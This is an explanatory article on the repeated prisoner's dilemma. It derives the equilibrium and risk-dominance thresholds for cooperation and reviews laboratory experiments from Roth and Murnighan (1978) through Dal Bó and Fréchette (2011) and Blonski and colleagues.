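# Cooperation in repeated games when it is an equilibrium and when it is not

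## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and when cooperation is an equilibrium

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players, each of whom chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will choose. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Economists use the game as a simple model of situations where private and common interests conflict, such as when two firms would both profit from high prices but each is tempted to undercut the other. If the game is played only once, a player who cares only about her own earnings has no reason to cooperate. If the same two players play repeatedly, either can respond to a defection in one round by defecting in the next, so cooperating may earn a player more over time than defecting.

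The game is about as old as modern game theory. The second of six examples in John Nash's 1950 dissertation has the same structure, though Nash gave it no particular emphasis, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. At about the same time, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had sophisticated subjects play a repeated version and found that they sometimes cooperated, although the equilibrium was to defect in every round. Nash read a draft and disputed what this result implied. Economists have since run the repeated game in many laboratories, and researchers have recently had learning algorithms and language models play it. To judge how any of these players behave, we first need to know when cooperation is in a player's interest.

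### Four payoffs, reduced to two

A player who defects on a cooperator earns the temptation payoff, T. Two cooperators each earn the reward, R, and two defectors each earn the punishment, P. A player who cooperates with a defector earns the sucker's payoff, S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. Researchers often also require 2R > T + S, so that two players who take turns exploiting each other earn less than two who always cooperate.

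A common choice is T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Both conditions hold, since 5 > 3 > 1 > 0 and 6 > 5.

Experimenters have used many different sets of payoffs, in different currencies, and four numbers make the games hard to compare. In their survey of the field, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, subtract P from every payoff and divide the result by R − P. Mutual defection is then worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1, and two numbers remain:

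g = (T − R) / (R − P), the temptation gain, which a player adds to her payoff by defecting on a cooperator;

ℓ = (P − S) / (R − P), the sucker's loss, which a player suffers by cooperating with a defector.

| Row player's payoff | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −ℓ |
| Defect | 1 + g | 0 |

With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, R − P is 2, so g = 2/2 = 1 and ℓ = 1/2. The gain from cheating equals the benefit of cooperating, and the loss from being cheated is half that.

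Like a change from Fahrenheit to Celsius, the rescaling changes the numbers but not how strategies compare. Dal Bó and Fréchette tested whether people also treat the rescaled games alike by adding the subtracted amount and the divisor as extra variables in their analysis of the pooled data. They found no significant effect of either on cooperation.

### A random ending in place of an infinite game

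Each play of the dilemma is a round, and the whole series of rounds with one partner is a supergame. If both players know which round is the last, repetition does not make cooperation an equilibrium. Both defect in the last round because there are no later rounds for their choices to affect. In the round before, neither player's choice can change what happens in the last, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) call this the unraveling of cooperation.

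The argument needs a known last round to start from. An infinite game has none, but it can't be played in a laboratory, so experimenters since Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan in 1978 have ended the game at random. After each round, the game continues with a known probability δ, called the continuation probability. A player in round 20 therefore expects as many further rounds as a player in round 1. The expected length of a supergame (the whole repeated game) is 1/(1 − δ) rounds, which is two rounds at δ = 0.5, four at 0.75 and ten at 0.9.

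Play reaches round 2 with probability δ, round 3 with probability δ², and so on. Seen from the start, a payoff of 1 in every round is worth

1 + δ + δ² + δ³ + … = 1/(1 − δ).

In the theory of infinitely repeated games, the same sum appears with δ as a discount factor, which measures how much a player values tomorrow's payoff relative to today's. A high chance of continuing has the same effect as patience. The two are equivalent only for a risk-neutral player, which the calculations below assume. Some authors write "indefinitely repeated" for games with a random ending; Dal Bó and Fréchette use that phrase and "infinitely repeated" interchangeably.

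The folk theorem describes which payoffs can arise in equilibrium in such a game. The equilibrium is subgame perfect, meaning that neither player can gain by deviating after any history of play, including histories that the two strategies would never produce. This excludes threats that a player would not want to carry out. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, prove that in a two-player game with sufficiently patient players, any feasible pair of average payoffs can arise in such an equilibrium if each player gets more than the lowest payoff her opponent could hold her to. In the prisoner's dilemma that lowest payoff is 0, because a player can always defect, and mutual cooperation gives each player 1. Constant defection is also an equilibrium, and so are many patterns of play in between, a multiplicity that the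 economist Jean Tirole called "an embarrassment of riches". The exact statement of the theorem depends, as Rasmusen (1992) notes, on what one means by "many", "outcome" and "equilibrium", but in the prisoner's dilemma patience makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it.

### How likely must another round be?

The folk theorem requires players to be "sufficiently" patient. For the prisoner's dilemma, we can use a strategy called Grim to work out exactly how patient they must be. Grim cooperates from round 1 until either player defects, then defects forever.

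Suppose a player knows that her partner follows Grim. If she cooperates throughout, she earns 1 in every round, which is worth 1/(1 − δ). If she defects now, she earns 1 + g in this round. Her partner then defects for ever, her best reply is to defect too, and both earn 0 from then on. So defecting is worth 1 + g in all. Cooperation is at least as good if

1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 1 ≥ (1 − δ)(1 + g), which rearranges to δ(1 + g) ≥ g, and so to

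δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

This is the equilibrium threshold. A bigger temptation calls for a better chance of another round.

A player gains nothing by cooperating for a while and defecting later, because the chance of continuation never changes and she faces the same comparison in every round. The threat is also credible. Once someone has defected, both Grim players defect for ever, and neither can do better than defect against a partner who always defects.

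No other strategy can support mutual cooperation at a lower δ than Grim, because no punishment is harsher. Grim holds a defector to 0 for the rest of the game, and a player can always get at least 0 by defecting.

Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, derives the threshold in the original payoffs as (T − R)/(T − P). For 5, 3, 1 and 0 it is 2/4, or 0.5. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, put experimental subjects in this position, against a computer that they knew played Grim. Mutual cooperation paid 75 points, defecting on a cooperator 120 and mutual defection 30. Cooperating throughout is therefore worth 75/(1 − δ) and defecting is worth 120 + 30δ/(1 − δ), and the two are equal at δ = 0.5. The threshold is the same as for the earlier payoffs because g is again 1.

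The sucker's loss ℓ does not appear in this threshold because the threshold assumes that the partner certainly plays Grim. A player who keeps cooperating with a Grim partner never meets a defection, and one who defects on him goes on defecting once he starts to punish her, so neither incurs ℓ.

### Other strategies

Grim is useful for finding the threshold, but it is only one of infinitely many strategies. A strategy is a complete plan that specifies what to do in round 1 and after every possible history. The strategies that matter most in this literature can be written as machines with one or two states.

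A player following Always Defect or Always Cooperate makes the same move in every round, whatever the other player does. Two players who both follow Always Cooperate are not in equilibrium at any δ, because either could gain by defecting in every round while the other kept cooperating.

Tit-for-tat cooperates in round 1 and then copies the partner's previous choice. A variant, suspicious tit-for-tat, starts with a defection instead. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout, but tit-for-tat is in general not subgame perfect. Suppose that two players are using it in the 5-3-1-0 game at δ = 0.75, and one defects once by mistake. Tit-for-tat requires the other to retaliate. If she does, the two take turns exploiting each other, and her expected payoff is about 3.7 in scaled units. If she lets the defection pass, both return to cooperation and her expected payoff is 4. A self-interested player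 would therefore not carry out the threat that tit-for-tat relies on to deter defection.

Win-stay-lose-shift cooperates in round 1, cooperates again after any round in which the two players made the same choice, and defects after any round in which their choices differed. A player using it repeats a choice that went well and changes one that went badly. Two such players punish a defection with a single round of mutual defection and then resume cooperating. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe the strategy as subgame perfect for patient enough players, which is true when the temptation to defect is modest. The defector loses a payoff of 1 in the next round, worth δ now, so the punishment deters defection only if the immediate gain from defecting, g, is no larger than δ. In the 5-3-1-0 game g is 1, so win-stay-lose-shift is not subgame perfect at any δ below 1.

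### When the partner may defect

A player in an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma can't be sure that the partner plays Grim, because Always Defect is also an equilibrium strategy and the partner may have chosen it. This doubt is called strategic uncertainty, and it makes the sucker's loss, which a player suffers by cooperating while the partner defects, relevant again. In *Prisoners' Other Dilemma*, Spagnolo and Blonski objected that the payoffs players receive when cheated play no role in the usual models of collusion. They argued that for many combinations of payoffs and patience, cooperation is an equilibrium but an implausible one.

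If both players can choose only between Grim and Always Defect, the supergame reduces to a table with four entries.

| Player's total expected payoff | Partner plays Grim | Partner plays Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Grim | 1/(1 − δ) | −ℓ |
| Always Defect | 1 + g | 0 |

A Grim player who meets Always Defect loses ℓ in round 1 and earns 0 from then on. When δ is above the equilibrium threshold, the best reply to Grim is Grim and the best reply to Always Defect is Always Defect. The choice between these two strategies is then a stag hunt and no longer a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, both players do best by joining a risky venture together, but a player who joins alone does badly.

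John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a way of choosing between two such equilibria in 1988. Let the player think that her partner is equally likely to do either thing, and call a strategy risk dominant if it is the better reply to that coin toss. Against an even mixture Grim earns half of 1/(1 − δ) − ℓ, and Always Defect earns half of 1 + g. Grim is at least as good if

1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g + ℓ,

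and the same algebra as before turns this into

δ ≥ (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ).

This is the risk-dominance threshold. It is the equilibrium threshold with g + ℓ in place of g, and it is always higher because ℓ is positive. For the 5-3-1-0 game it is 1.5/2.5, or 0.6.

Lowering S from 0 to −3, with the other payoffs unchanged, widens the gap between the two thresholds. The temptation gain is still 1, so cooperation is still an equilibrium from δ = 0.5 upwards. But the sucker's loss rises from 0.5 to 2, which raises the risk-dominance threshold from 0.6 to 0.75.

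An even chance is a convention, of course. No one has to believe it. One can instead leave the belief open and ask how sure of her partner a player needs to be. Let p be the probability she gives to Grim. Playing Grim earns p/(1 − δ) − (1 − p)ℓ, and playing Always Defect earns p(1 + g). Setting the two equal and solving for p gives

p = (1 − δ)ℓ / (1 − (1 − δ)(1 + g − ℓ)).

Always Defect is the better choice below this value, and Grim is better above it. The range of beliefs from 0 up to this point is the basin of attraction of Always Defect, and its size is p. Vespa, Weidman and Wilson (2021), in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, treat it as a measure of how risky an attempt to cooperate is. Their reasoning is easiest to follow when g and ℓ are equal. Cooperating in round 1 then lowers that round's payoff by g whichever strategy the partner has chosen, but it brings a future worth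 δ/(1 − δ) if the partner plays Grim. The critical belief is the loss g divided by the value of that future.

The formula holds when δ is at or above the equilibrium threshold, and it gives exactly 1 at the threshold. Below the threshold, its output is not a probability. For example, it gives 3 for the 5-3-1-0 game at δ = 0.4. When δ is this low, Always Defect is the best reply even to a partner who is certain to play Grim, so researchers set the basin to 1.

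For the 5-3-1-0 game, three values of δ give the following.

| Continuation probability | Expected rounds | Basin of Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | about 0.06 |

At δ = 0.6, a player should cooperate only if she thinks her partner is at least as likely to play Grim as Always Defect. At δ = 0.75, a one-in-five chance of meeting a Grim partner is enough, because the gains from cooperating with that partner offset the losses from being cheated by the other four. At δ = 0.9, she needs only a one-in-seventeen chance. The basin of Always Defect shrinks as δ rises, but it never reaches zero if the sucker's loss is positive.

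Andres fixes the belief p and solves the same relation for the lowest δ at which Grim is the better choice. For the 5-3-1-0 game, his formula reduces to (1 + p)/(1 + 3p). This gives the equilibrium threshold of 0.5 when the player is certain that her partner will play Grim (p = 1), and the risk-dominance threshold of 0.6 when she thinks the chance is even (p = 0.5). A belief of 0.9 gives about 0.51.

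### Is it fair to compare only Grim and Always Defect?

This analysis considers only two of infinitely many strategies, Grim and Always Defect. Blonski and Spagnolo (2015), in *Prisoners' other Dilemma*, give the fullest defence of this restriction. Against a partner who is willing to cooperate, every strategy that starts by cooperating and never defects first earns the same. Against Always Defect, no such strategy does better than Grim, which loses ℓ once and then stops cooperating. Grim is therefore the least risky way to attempt cooperation, so if Grim is too risky, every other such strategy is too.

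Tit-for-tat would do equally well in this comparison, since Always Defect exploits it only in the first round. Win-stay-lose-shift would do worse, because it cooperates again after each round of mutual defection, so Always Defect exploits it every second round.

When researchers apply "risk dominance" to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they use a simple two-strategy test taken from Harsanyi and Selten's larger theory. The general definition in that theory uses a procedure that adjusts the players' beliefs step by step along a continuous path until they settle on one equilibrium. Blonski and Spagnolo point out that the procedure is defined only for finite games, and that in an infinite game the path need not be unique or even exist. The full theory would not have helped anyway, because in their book Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to whichever equilibrium gives both players a higher payoff.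 The theory would therefore select cooperation whenever it was an equilibrium, and the sucker's payoff would again have no effect. (Harsanyi reversed that priority in 1995.)

The number it produces has some independent support. In *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011) started from axioms that a rule for choosing between equilibria should satisfy and derived a single critical discount factor, strictly above the usual one. Blonski and Spagnolo show that their own measure of risk yields the same value. The two results share two authors, so they are not fully independent, but one derivation starts from axioms and the other from a measure of risk.

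### Three regions

The two thresholds divide the possible values of δ into three regions. In the 5-3-1-0 game the boundaries are at 0.5 and 0.6.

Below 0.5, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. A player who understood the game and cared only about her own earnings would defect even if she trusted her partner completely.

When δ is between 0.5 and 0.6, cooperation is an equilibrium but is not risk dominant. At δ = 0.55, the basin of Always Defect is about 0.69, so a player must be more than about 69% sure that her partner will cooperate before cooperating is worth the risk. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection can both be rational in this range, depending on whether the players trust each other.

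From 0.6 upwards, cooperation is both an equilibrium and risk dominant. Within this range, the confidence a player needs that the other will cooperate varies from even odds to almost none. The size of the basin is therefore more informative than risk dominance alone, and the pooled laboratory data show that people respond to it.

Always Defect is an equilibrium in all three regions. If the partner will defect in every round whatever happens, the best reply at any value of δ is to defect in every round too. Two players who defect throughout at δ = 0.9 are therefore in equilibrium, though it is the worse of two, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

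In the lowest region, mutual cooperation in every round is not an equilibrium, but taking turns may be. In the 5-3-1-0 game, two players can agree to alternate between earning 5 and 0, and to defect forever if either departs from this pattern. The player whose turn it is to earn 0 gives up the 1 she could get by defecting in order to earn 5 in the next round, which is worthwhile whenever δ is at least 0.25. At δ = 0.4, then, the game has an equilibrium in which exactly one player cooperates in each round. Dal Bó and Fréchette leave such cases out when they first test the equilibrium condition. A cooperative choice below the threshold does not by itself prove that a player has miscalculated.

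Finally, the thresholds apply only if players care about nothing but their own payoffs T, R, P and S. A player who also values what her partner earns gains less from cheating, and as Duffy and colleagues note, this kind of concern lowers the continuation probability at which cooperation becomes an equilibrium. A threshold of 0.5 computed from money alone may therefore be too high for her.

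## Laboratory experiments from 1978 to 2011

In 1978, Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan ran the first experiment in which a repeated prisoner's dilemma ended at random, which made it possible to compare people's choices with the equilibrium threshold. Dal Bó and Fréchette note in their survey that the payoffs rescale to g = ℓ = 0.5. So cooperation is an equilibrium when δ is at least 1/3 and risk dominant when δ is at least 1/2. Each subject played one supergame at each of three continuation probabilities.

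Five years later, *Expecting Continued Play in Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Murnighan and Roth, 1983) reported a larger experiment with twelve sets of payoffs and the same three probabilities. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) presents the two sets of results side by side.

| Share cooperating in round 1 | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and Murnighan, 121 subjects | 19% | 29.75% | 36.36% |
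| Murnighan and Roth, 252 subjects | 17.83% | 37.48% | 29.07% |

In the first experiment, cooperation rose slightly with δ. At δ = 0.895 the basin of Always Defect is about 0.06, so a subject who thought there was even a one in ten chance of meeting a Grim partner would have expected to earn more by cooperating. Nearly two thirds of the subjects still defected in round 1. In the second experiment, cooperation rose from the first probability to the second and then fell.

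In both experiments, subjects cooperated more on average when cooperation was an equilibrium, so neither refuted the theory. Murnighan and Roth's *Expecting Continued Play in Prisoner's Dilemma Games* also compares several models of how people play. It reports that the payoffs and the continuation probability jointly affected cooperation, and that the equilibrium model predicted the result best. But the simplest prediction, that a higher continuation probability brings more cooperation, held in only one of the two experiments. Roth reviewed the evidence in 1995 and wrote that "the results remain equivocal."

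According to Dal Bó, two experiments from the 1990s had supported the same conclusion. Robert Feinberg and Thomas Husted presented the dilemma as a market with two firms and shrank the payoffs by a set percentage after every round. Subjects cooperated slightly more when the payoffs shrank more slowly. Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal studied contributions to a public good, where each subject knew her own cost of contributing but not the others'. Contributions rose from 29% in one-shot play to 40% when the same people met for at least twenty rounds and then continued with probability 0.9. Palfrey and Rosenthal commented that repetition does make people more cooperative, as is commonly claimed, but not by much.

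### Faults in the early designs

The design of Roth and Murnighan's two experiments could have hidden a larger effect. Their subjects played against the experimenter, who followed either tit-for-tat or Grim. Dal Bó objects that watching how this opponent behaved may have influenced the subjects. They also had no chance to learn how other people play. Whether a group settles on cooperation or defection depends on what its members come to expect of each other, and an experiment with a programmed opponent can't show how those expectations develop.

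The 1978 experiment also awarded a prize to the best player instead of paying subjects in proportion to their points. Dal Bó points out that this made the experiment a constant-sum game, since one subject could improve her chance of the prize only by reducing someone else's. A subject who wants to finish first may also take gambles that lower her average score. The thresholds compare average payoffs, so they do not necessarily describe what she should do.

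Finally, each subject played only one supergame per treatment. Someone who discovered halfway through that her defection had made the other player stop cooperating could not start again with a new partner and use what she had learnt. Dal Bó and Fréchette consider this the main reason later experiments found much more cooperation.

### The future, or just a longer game?

Dal Bó changed all three features. He recruited 390 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, had them play each other on computers, and paid them in proportion to their points. In each treatment a subject played one unpaid practice supergame and then up to ten paid ones, each with a new partner. He arranged the pairs so that a subject's actions could not affect the choices of anyone she would meet later, even through a chain of partners. Otherwise subjects might have treated the whole session as one long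 game and cooperated to keep up the general standard of behaviour.

He also dealt with an ambiguity in every earlier experiment with a random ending. Raising δ makes another round more likely, but it also makes the game longer on average, and people might cooperate more in longer games even when they know which round is the last and the threat of punishment unravels. In half of his sessions, a subject publicly rolled a four-sided die after each round, which gave continuation probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 0.75. In the other half, everyone knew that the games would last exactly one, two or four rounds, the same as the expected lengths of the games with the die.

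Dal Bó excluded the first three supergames of each treatment, when subjects were still learning. In later supergames, when a die decided whether play continued, subjects cooperated about 9% of the time in one-shot play, 27% at δ = 0.5 and 38% at δ = 0.75. The rate roughly quadrupled from one-shot play to δ = 0.75, whereas it had less than doubled in the experiments of 1978 and 1983.

Much of the difference in cooperation rates emerged with practice. In the first paid supergame the three rates were 26%, 28% and 40%, which would have been about as inconclusive as the earlier results. By the eighth they were 5%, 36% and 54%. Subjects had learnt to defect when there were no future rounds and, less steadily, to cooperate at δ = 0.75.

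The comparison with games with fixed endings shows that length alone does not explain the rise. In both columns below, subjects could expect a game to last four rounds when it started.

| Share cooperating | Random ending, δ = 0.75 | Exactly four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 46% | 35% |
| Round 2 | 41% | 22% |
| Round 3 | 39% | 19% |
| Round 4 | 35% | 11% |

In the fixed game, cooperation fell to about the one-shot rate in round 4, the last round. In the game with the die, subjects in round 4 could expect as many further rounds as in round 1, and their cooperation rate was more than three times that in the fixed game. Cooperation was already higher with the die in round 1, so some subjects must have taken the ending into account from the beginning. The round 1 gap was wider in the shorter games, where 31% cooperated at δ = 0.5 and 13% cooperated in games of exactly two rounds.

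In an additional experiment, Dal Bó asked subjects to estimate how long a game with a die would last, and 92.7% gave the correct length or a shorter one. Overestimating the length therefore can't account for the extra cooperation.

The fixed-length games fit the theory less well. Self-interested players who reason backwards from the last round should defect in all four rounds, yet a third of these fairly experienced subjects cooperated in round 1. Subjects moved slowly towards the prediction, with cooperation over all rounds of the four-round game falling from 32% in the first supergame to 21% in the tenth. Dal Bó suggests that people rarely face a definite last meeting in ordinary life and bring to the laboratory habits suited to open-ended relationships.

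### Two similar games with different equilibria

A rise in cooperation with δ is weak evidence that the equilibrium threshold itself affects behaviour, because many other accounts of human behaviour also predict this rise. Dal Bó therefore ran every treatment with two similar-looking sets of payoffs, one with an equilibrium threshold below 0.5 and the other with a threshold above it.

| | T | R | P | S | g | ℓ | Equilibrium threshold |
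|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 100 | 65 | 35 | 10 | 1.17 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Second game | 100 | 75 | 45 | 10 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 0.45 |

At δ = 0.5, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only in the second game. Both players cooperated in 18.83% of rounds in that game, compared with 3.17% in the first. Different people played the two games, but this is unlikely to explain the gap, because in one-shot play the subjects with the second game's payoffs reached mutual cooperation less often than the others (0.27% of cases, compared with 2.98%). At δ = 0.75, where cooperation is an equilibrium in both games, the rates were close, at about 21% and 26%.

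The sum of g and ℓ is 2 in both games, so they share a risk-dominance threshold of two thirds. At δ = 0.5, cooperation was risk dominant in neither game, so the comparison isolates the equilibrium condition unusually well. The lack of risk dominance also helps to explain why mutual cooperation remained rare even where it was an equilibrium. The basin of Always Defect in the second game was 0.875, so cooperating was the better choice only for a subject who was at least 87.5% sure that her partner would cooperate.

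The difference between the two games is smaller if we count individual choices instead of pairs in which both subjects cooperated. Subjects cooperated about 17% of the time in the first game and 32% in the second. Most of the cooperation in the first game was one-sided.

Taking turns to cooperate is an equilibrium at δ = 0.5 in the first game but not in the second. If both players keep alternating, the one whose turn it is to earn 10 expects 80 points in total. If she defects for good, she expects 70 points in the first game, where mutual defection pays 35 a round, but 90 in the second, where it pays 45. Dal Bó therefore expected more outcomes in which only one player cooperates in the first game. He found slightly more, 28.57% against 25.50%, but chance could easily produce that difference. He also displayed a random number every ten seconds that pairs could have used to coordinate their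 turns, but subjects ignored it. People thus responded to the equilibrium that is easy to see and hardly at all to the one that takes a calculation.

The order of the treatments mattered at least as much as the payoffs. Some sessions began with one-shot games and moved up to δ = 0.75, and others ran in the opposite direction. In the middle treatment, δ = 0.5, subjects cooperated 15.3% of the time when they had just played one-shot games and 37.97% when they had just played at 0.75. The incentives were identical, and subjects differed only in what they had seen others do. Responding to that experience can be rational in a game with several equilibria, because past behaviour is a sensible guide to which equilibrium others will play.

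Dal Bó's experiment largely settled Roth's question by showing that the prospect of future rounds raises cooperation substantially, and that the effect depends on payoffs as well as on the length of the game. But at δ = 0.75 subjects still defected more often than they cooperated. Ten supergames might have been too few for cooperation to develop, or the fact that cooperation is an equilibrium might not be enough to produce it.

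### Six treatments and up to 77 supergames

To find out, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, gave subjects far more practice. They recruited 266 undergraduates at New York University. Each stayed in one treatment for the whole session and played between 23 and 77 supergames, with a randomly chosen partner for each one. The temptation payoff was always 50 points, the punishment payoff 25 and the sucker's payoff 12. The reward for mutual cooperation was 32, 40 or 48, and δ was 0.5 or 0.75, giving six treatments with three sessions each.

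Raising the reward lowers both thresholds because it reduces the temptation to defect and makes cooperation worth more. A player who defects on a cooperator gains 18 points when R = 32 but only 2 when R = 48.

| δ | R | Equilibrium threshold | Risk-dominance threshold | Region | Cooperation, first supergame | Cooperation, all supergames | Always Defect, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | Not an equilibrium | 34% | 10% | 92% |
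| 0.5 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | Equilibrium, not risk dominant | 54% | 19% | 78% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | Equilibrium, not risk dominant | 34% | 26% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | Risk dominant | 57% | 39% | 53% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | Risk dominant | 37% | 61% | 11% |
| 0.75 | 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | Risk dominant | 57% | 85% | 0% |

The two cooperation columns give first-round cooperation rates. The last column comes from strategy frequency estimation, a statistical method for estimating, from observed choices, the share of players who use each strategy on a fixed list. Dal Bó and Fréchette applied it to the supergames that began after a subject's 110th round of the session. Every strategy on their list except the one in that column starts by cooperating, so the rest of each group is roughly the share who would cooperate in the first round of a supergame late in the session.

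The theory predicts behavior poorly in the first supergame. Subjects with R = 32 cooperated equally often at continuation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.75, although cooperation was an equilibrium at only one of them. With R = 40, fewer subjects cooperated at 0.75 than at 0.5. Over the whole session, however, the cooperation rate with R = 40 was 61% at 0.75 and 19% at 0.5.

In these first supergames, subjects faced human partners and earned money for every point, yet a higher δ did not reliably raise cooperation. Murnighan and Roth's use of a programmed opponent and a prize therefore can't be the whole reason they saw no steady rise in cooperation as δ increased. Inexperience is enough to produce that result, and Dal Bó and Fréchette's later estimates from pooled data suggest that the 1978 experiment would have found a much larger effect of δ with experienced subjects.

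If we group the treatments by region, we can follow the same people's first-round choices through the session. Here the rounds continue from one supergame to the next.

| Region | Supergames starting in rounds 1–10 | Supergames starting in rounds 111–120 |
|---|---|---|
| Not an equilibrium | 29% | 5.5% |
| Equilibrium, not risk dominant | 31% | 22% |
| Risk dominant | 47% | 71% |

When cooperation was not an equilibrium, it fell in all three sessions and never rose above 10% after the 50th round, about the level that other researchers have found in one-shot games. Students with no training in the theory came close to its prediction through practice alone. Most of them cooperated less than they might have at the start and hardly at all by the end, which is hard to reconcile with a general taste for cooperation strong enough to override these incentives.

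Where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, the cooperation rate fell to about 14% by the middle of the session and then recovered a little, ending below where it had started. Cooperation held up better in one of the two treatments in this group, with δ = 0.75 and R = 32. About a third of subjects there were still using tit-for-tat late in the session, although δ was only just above the equilibrium threshold and the basin of attraction of Always Defect was 0.81. These subjects were more optimistic about each other than the payoffs warranted, or more willing to lose a few points to find out whether others would cooperate.

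Economists applying the theory to firms had often assumed that players who can sustain cooperation will do so. Tirole described this as one natural way to choose among the many equilibria. Dal Bó and Fréchette's subjects had dozens of supergames in which to find the better equilibrium, but in these two treatments most ended up in the worse one.

### Why risk dominance was not enough

In the risk-dominant treatments, cooperation rose on average, but outcomes varied widely. With δ = 0.75 and R = 48, all three sessions reached high rates of cooperation. With δ = 0.5 and R = 48, cooperation averaged 39% over the session, compared with 57% in the first supergame. Of the nine sessions in the risk-dominant treatments, six had more cooperation in the last supergame than in the first, and three had less.

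The treatment with δ = 0.5 and R = 48 is the hardest to explain from the equilibrium condition. Its threshold is 0.08, so δ was more than six times as high as it needed to be for cooperation to be an equilibrium. Yet about half of the experienced subjects played Always Defect. Greed is an unlikely motive, because defecting against a cooperator gained only 2 points, or 1.2 cents. But cooperating with a defector lost 13 points, and subjects had little time to earn them back because the game had an even chance of ending after each round.

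Dal Bó and Fréchette compare this treatment with the one where δ = 0.75 and R = 40. This treatment is more favourable to cooperation in that δ exceeds the equilibrium threshold by more (0.42 against 0.35), but less favourable in that the basin of Always Defect is larger (0.38 against 0.27). Subjects cooperated far more in the other treatment, as one would expect from the basins. Across all six treatments, a larger basin went with less cooperation in the last supergame. Once Dal Bó and Fréchette controlled for the size of the basin, whether cooperation was an equilibrium or risk dominant made no significant difference.

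They also looked at what changed individual subjects' behavior from one supergame to the next. In every treatment, subjects were more likely to open with cooperation if their last partner had done so. The effect ranged from 7 percentage points, with δ = 0.5 and R = 32, to 34 points, with δ = 0.75 and R = 40. In most treatments, subjects also cooperated more after a long supergame than after a short one, although the length of one supergame has no bearing on the next. Subjects seem to have been using experience to estimate how many of the others were cooperative and how long a game was likely to last, although they had already been told the latter.

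This kind of learning makes the outcome depend partly on luck. A few cooperative partners or long supergames early in a session can lead the whole group to expect more cooperation, and therefore to cooperate more. Sessions with identical rules can therefore develop different levels of cooperation.

To estimate how more experience would affect cooperation, Dal Bó and Fréchette fitted a learning model to each subject and used it to simulate 1,000 sessions per treatment. Each session ran for 1,000 supergames, whereas no real subject had played more than 77. Simulated cooperation fell below 5% where it was not an equilibrium, and to about the one-shot level where it was an equilibrium but not risk dominant. With R = 48, it approached 100% when δ = 0.75 but stayed at around 40% when δ = 0.5. The model followed the observed sessions closely, with average differences of about 5%, but its results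 for longer sessions are extrapolations. It also allows subjects only two strategies, Always Defect and tit-for-tat, though these account for 80% of the late data.

A possible objection is that subjects might have treated the session as one long game, because each session had only 12 to 20 people and the same two usually met more than once without knowing it. Dal Bó's earlier matching scheme had ruled this out. Dal Bó and Fréchette reply that cooperation fell to one-shot levels where it was not an equilibrium, which should not have happened if a larger game had been supporting it. They add that John Duffy and Jack Ochs, using groups of similar size, found that random rematching was not enough to produce cooperation between strangers.

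Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that cooperation may have to be an equilibrium to last as subjects gain experience, but that neither being an equilibrium nor being risk dominant is enough to make it last. In their experiment, the evidence that it has to be an equilibrium comes from a single treatment with 44 subjects, though Dal Bó's comparison of two similar games also supports it. Their conclusion that neither condition is enough is safer, because one clear counterexample to each can establish it.

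### Changing only the sucker's loss

In Dal Bó and Fréchette's design, changing the reward R changes both g and ℓ, so both thresholds move at once. Finding out which threshold people respond to requires changing only the sucker's payoff. Blonski and colleagues did this in the experiment that accompanied their axioms for choosing between equilibria. Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey lists nine combinations of δ, g and ℓ from that experiment, and we can calculate both thresholds from them.

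| δ | g | ℓ | Equilibrium threshold | Risk-dominance threshold | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.80 | Not an equilibrium |
| 0.75 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.80 | Equilibrium, not risk dominant |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.33 | 0.80 | Equilibrium, not risk dominant |
| 0.75 | 1 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.90 | Equilibrium, not risk dominant |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | Risk dominant |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.43 | 0.67 | Risk dominant |
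| 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.57 | Risk dominant |
| 0.875 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.80 | Risk dominant |
| 0.875 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.33 | 0.80 | Risk dominant |

Two of these treatments have δ = 0.75 and g = 1 and differ only in the sucker's loss, which is 1 or 8. The equilibrium threshold is 0.5 in both, but the larger loss raises the basin of Always Defect from a third to 0.8. A subject who thinks her partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect should therefore cooperate when the loss is 1 and defect when it is 8, whereas the threshold alone would predict the same behaviour in both treatments.

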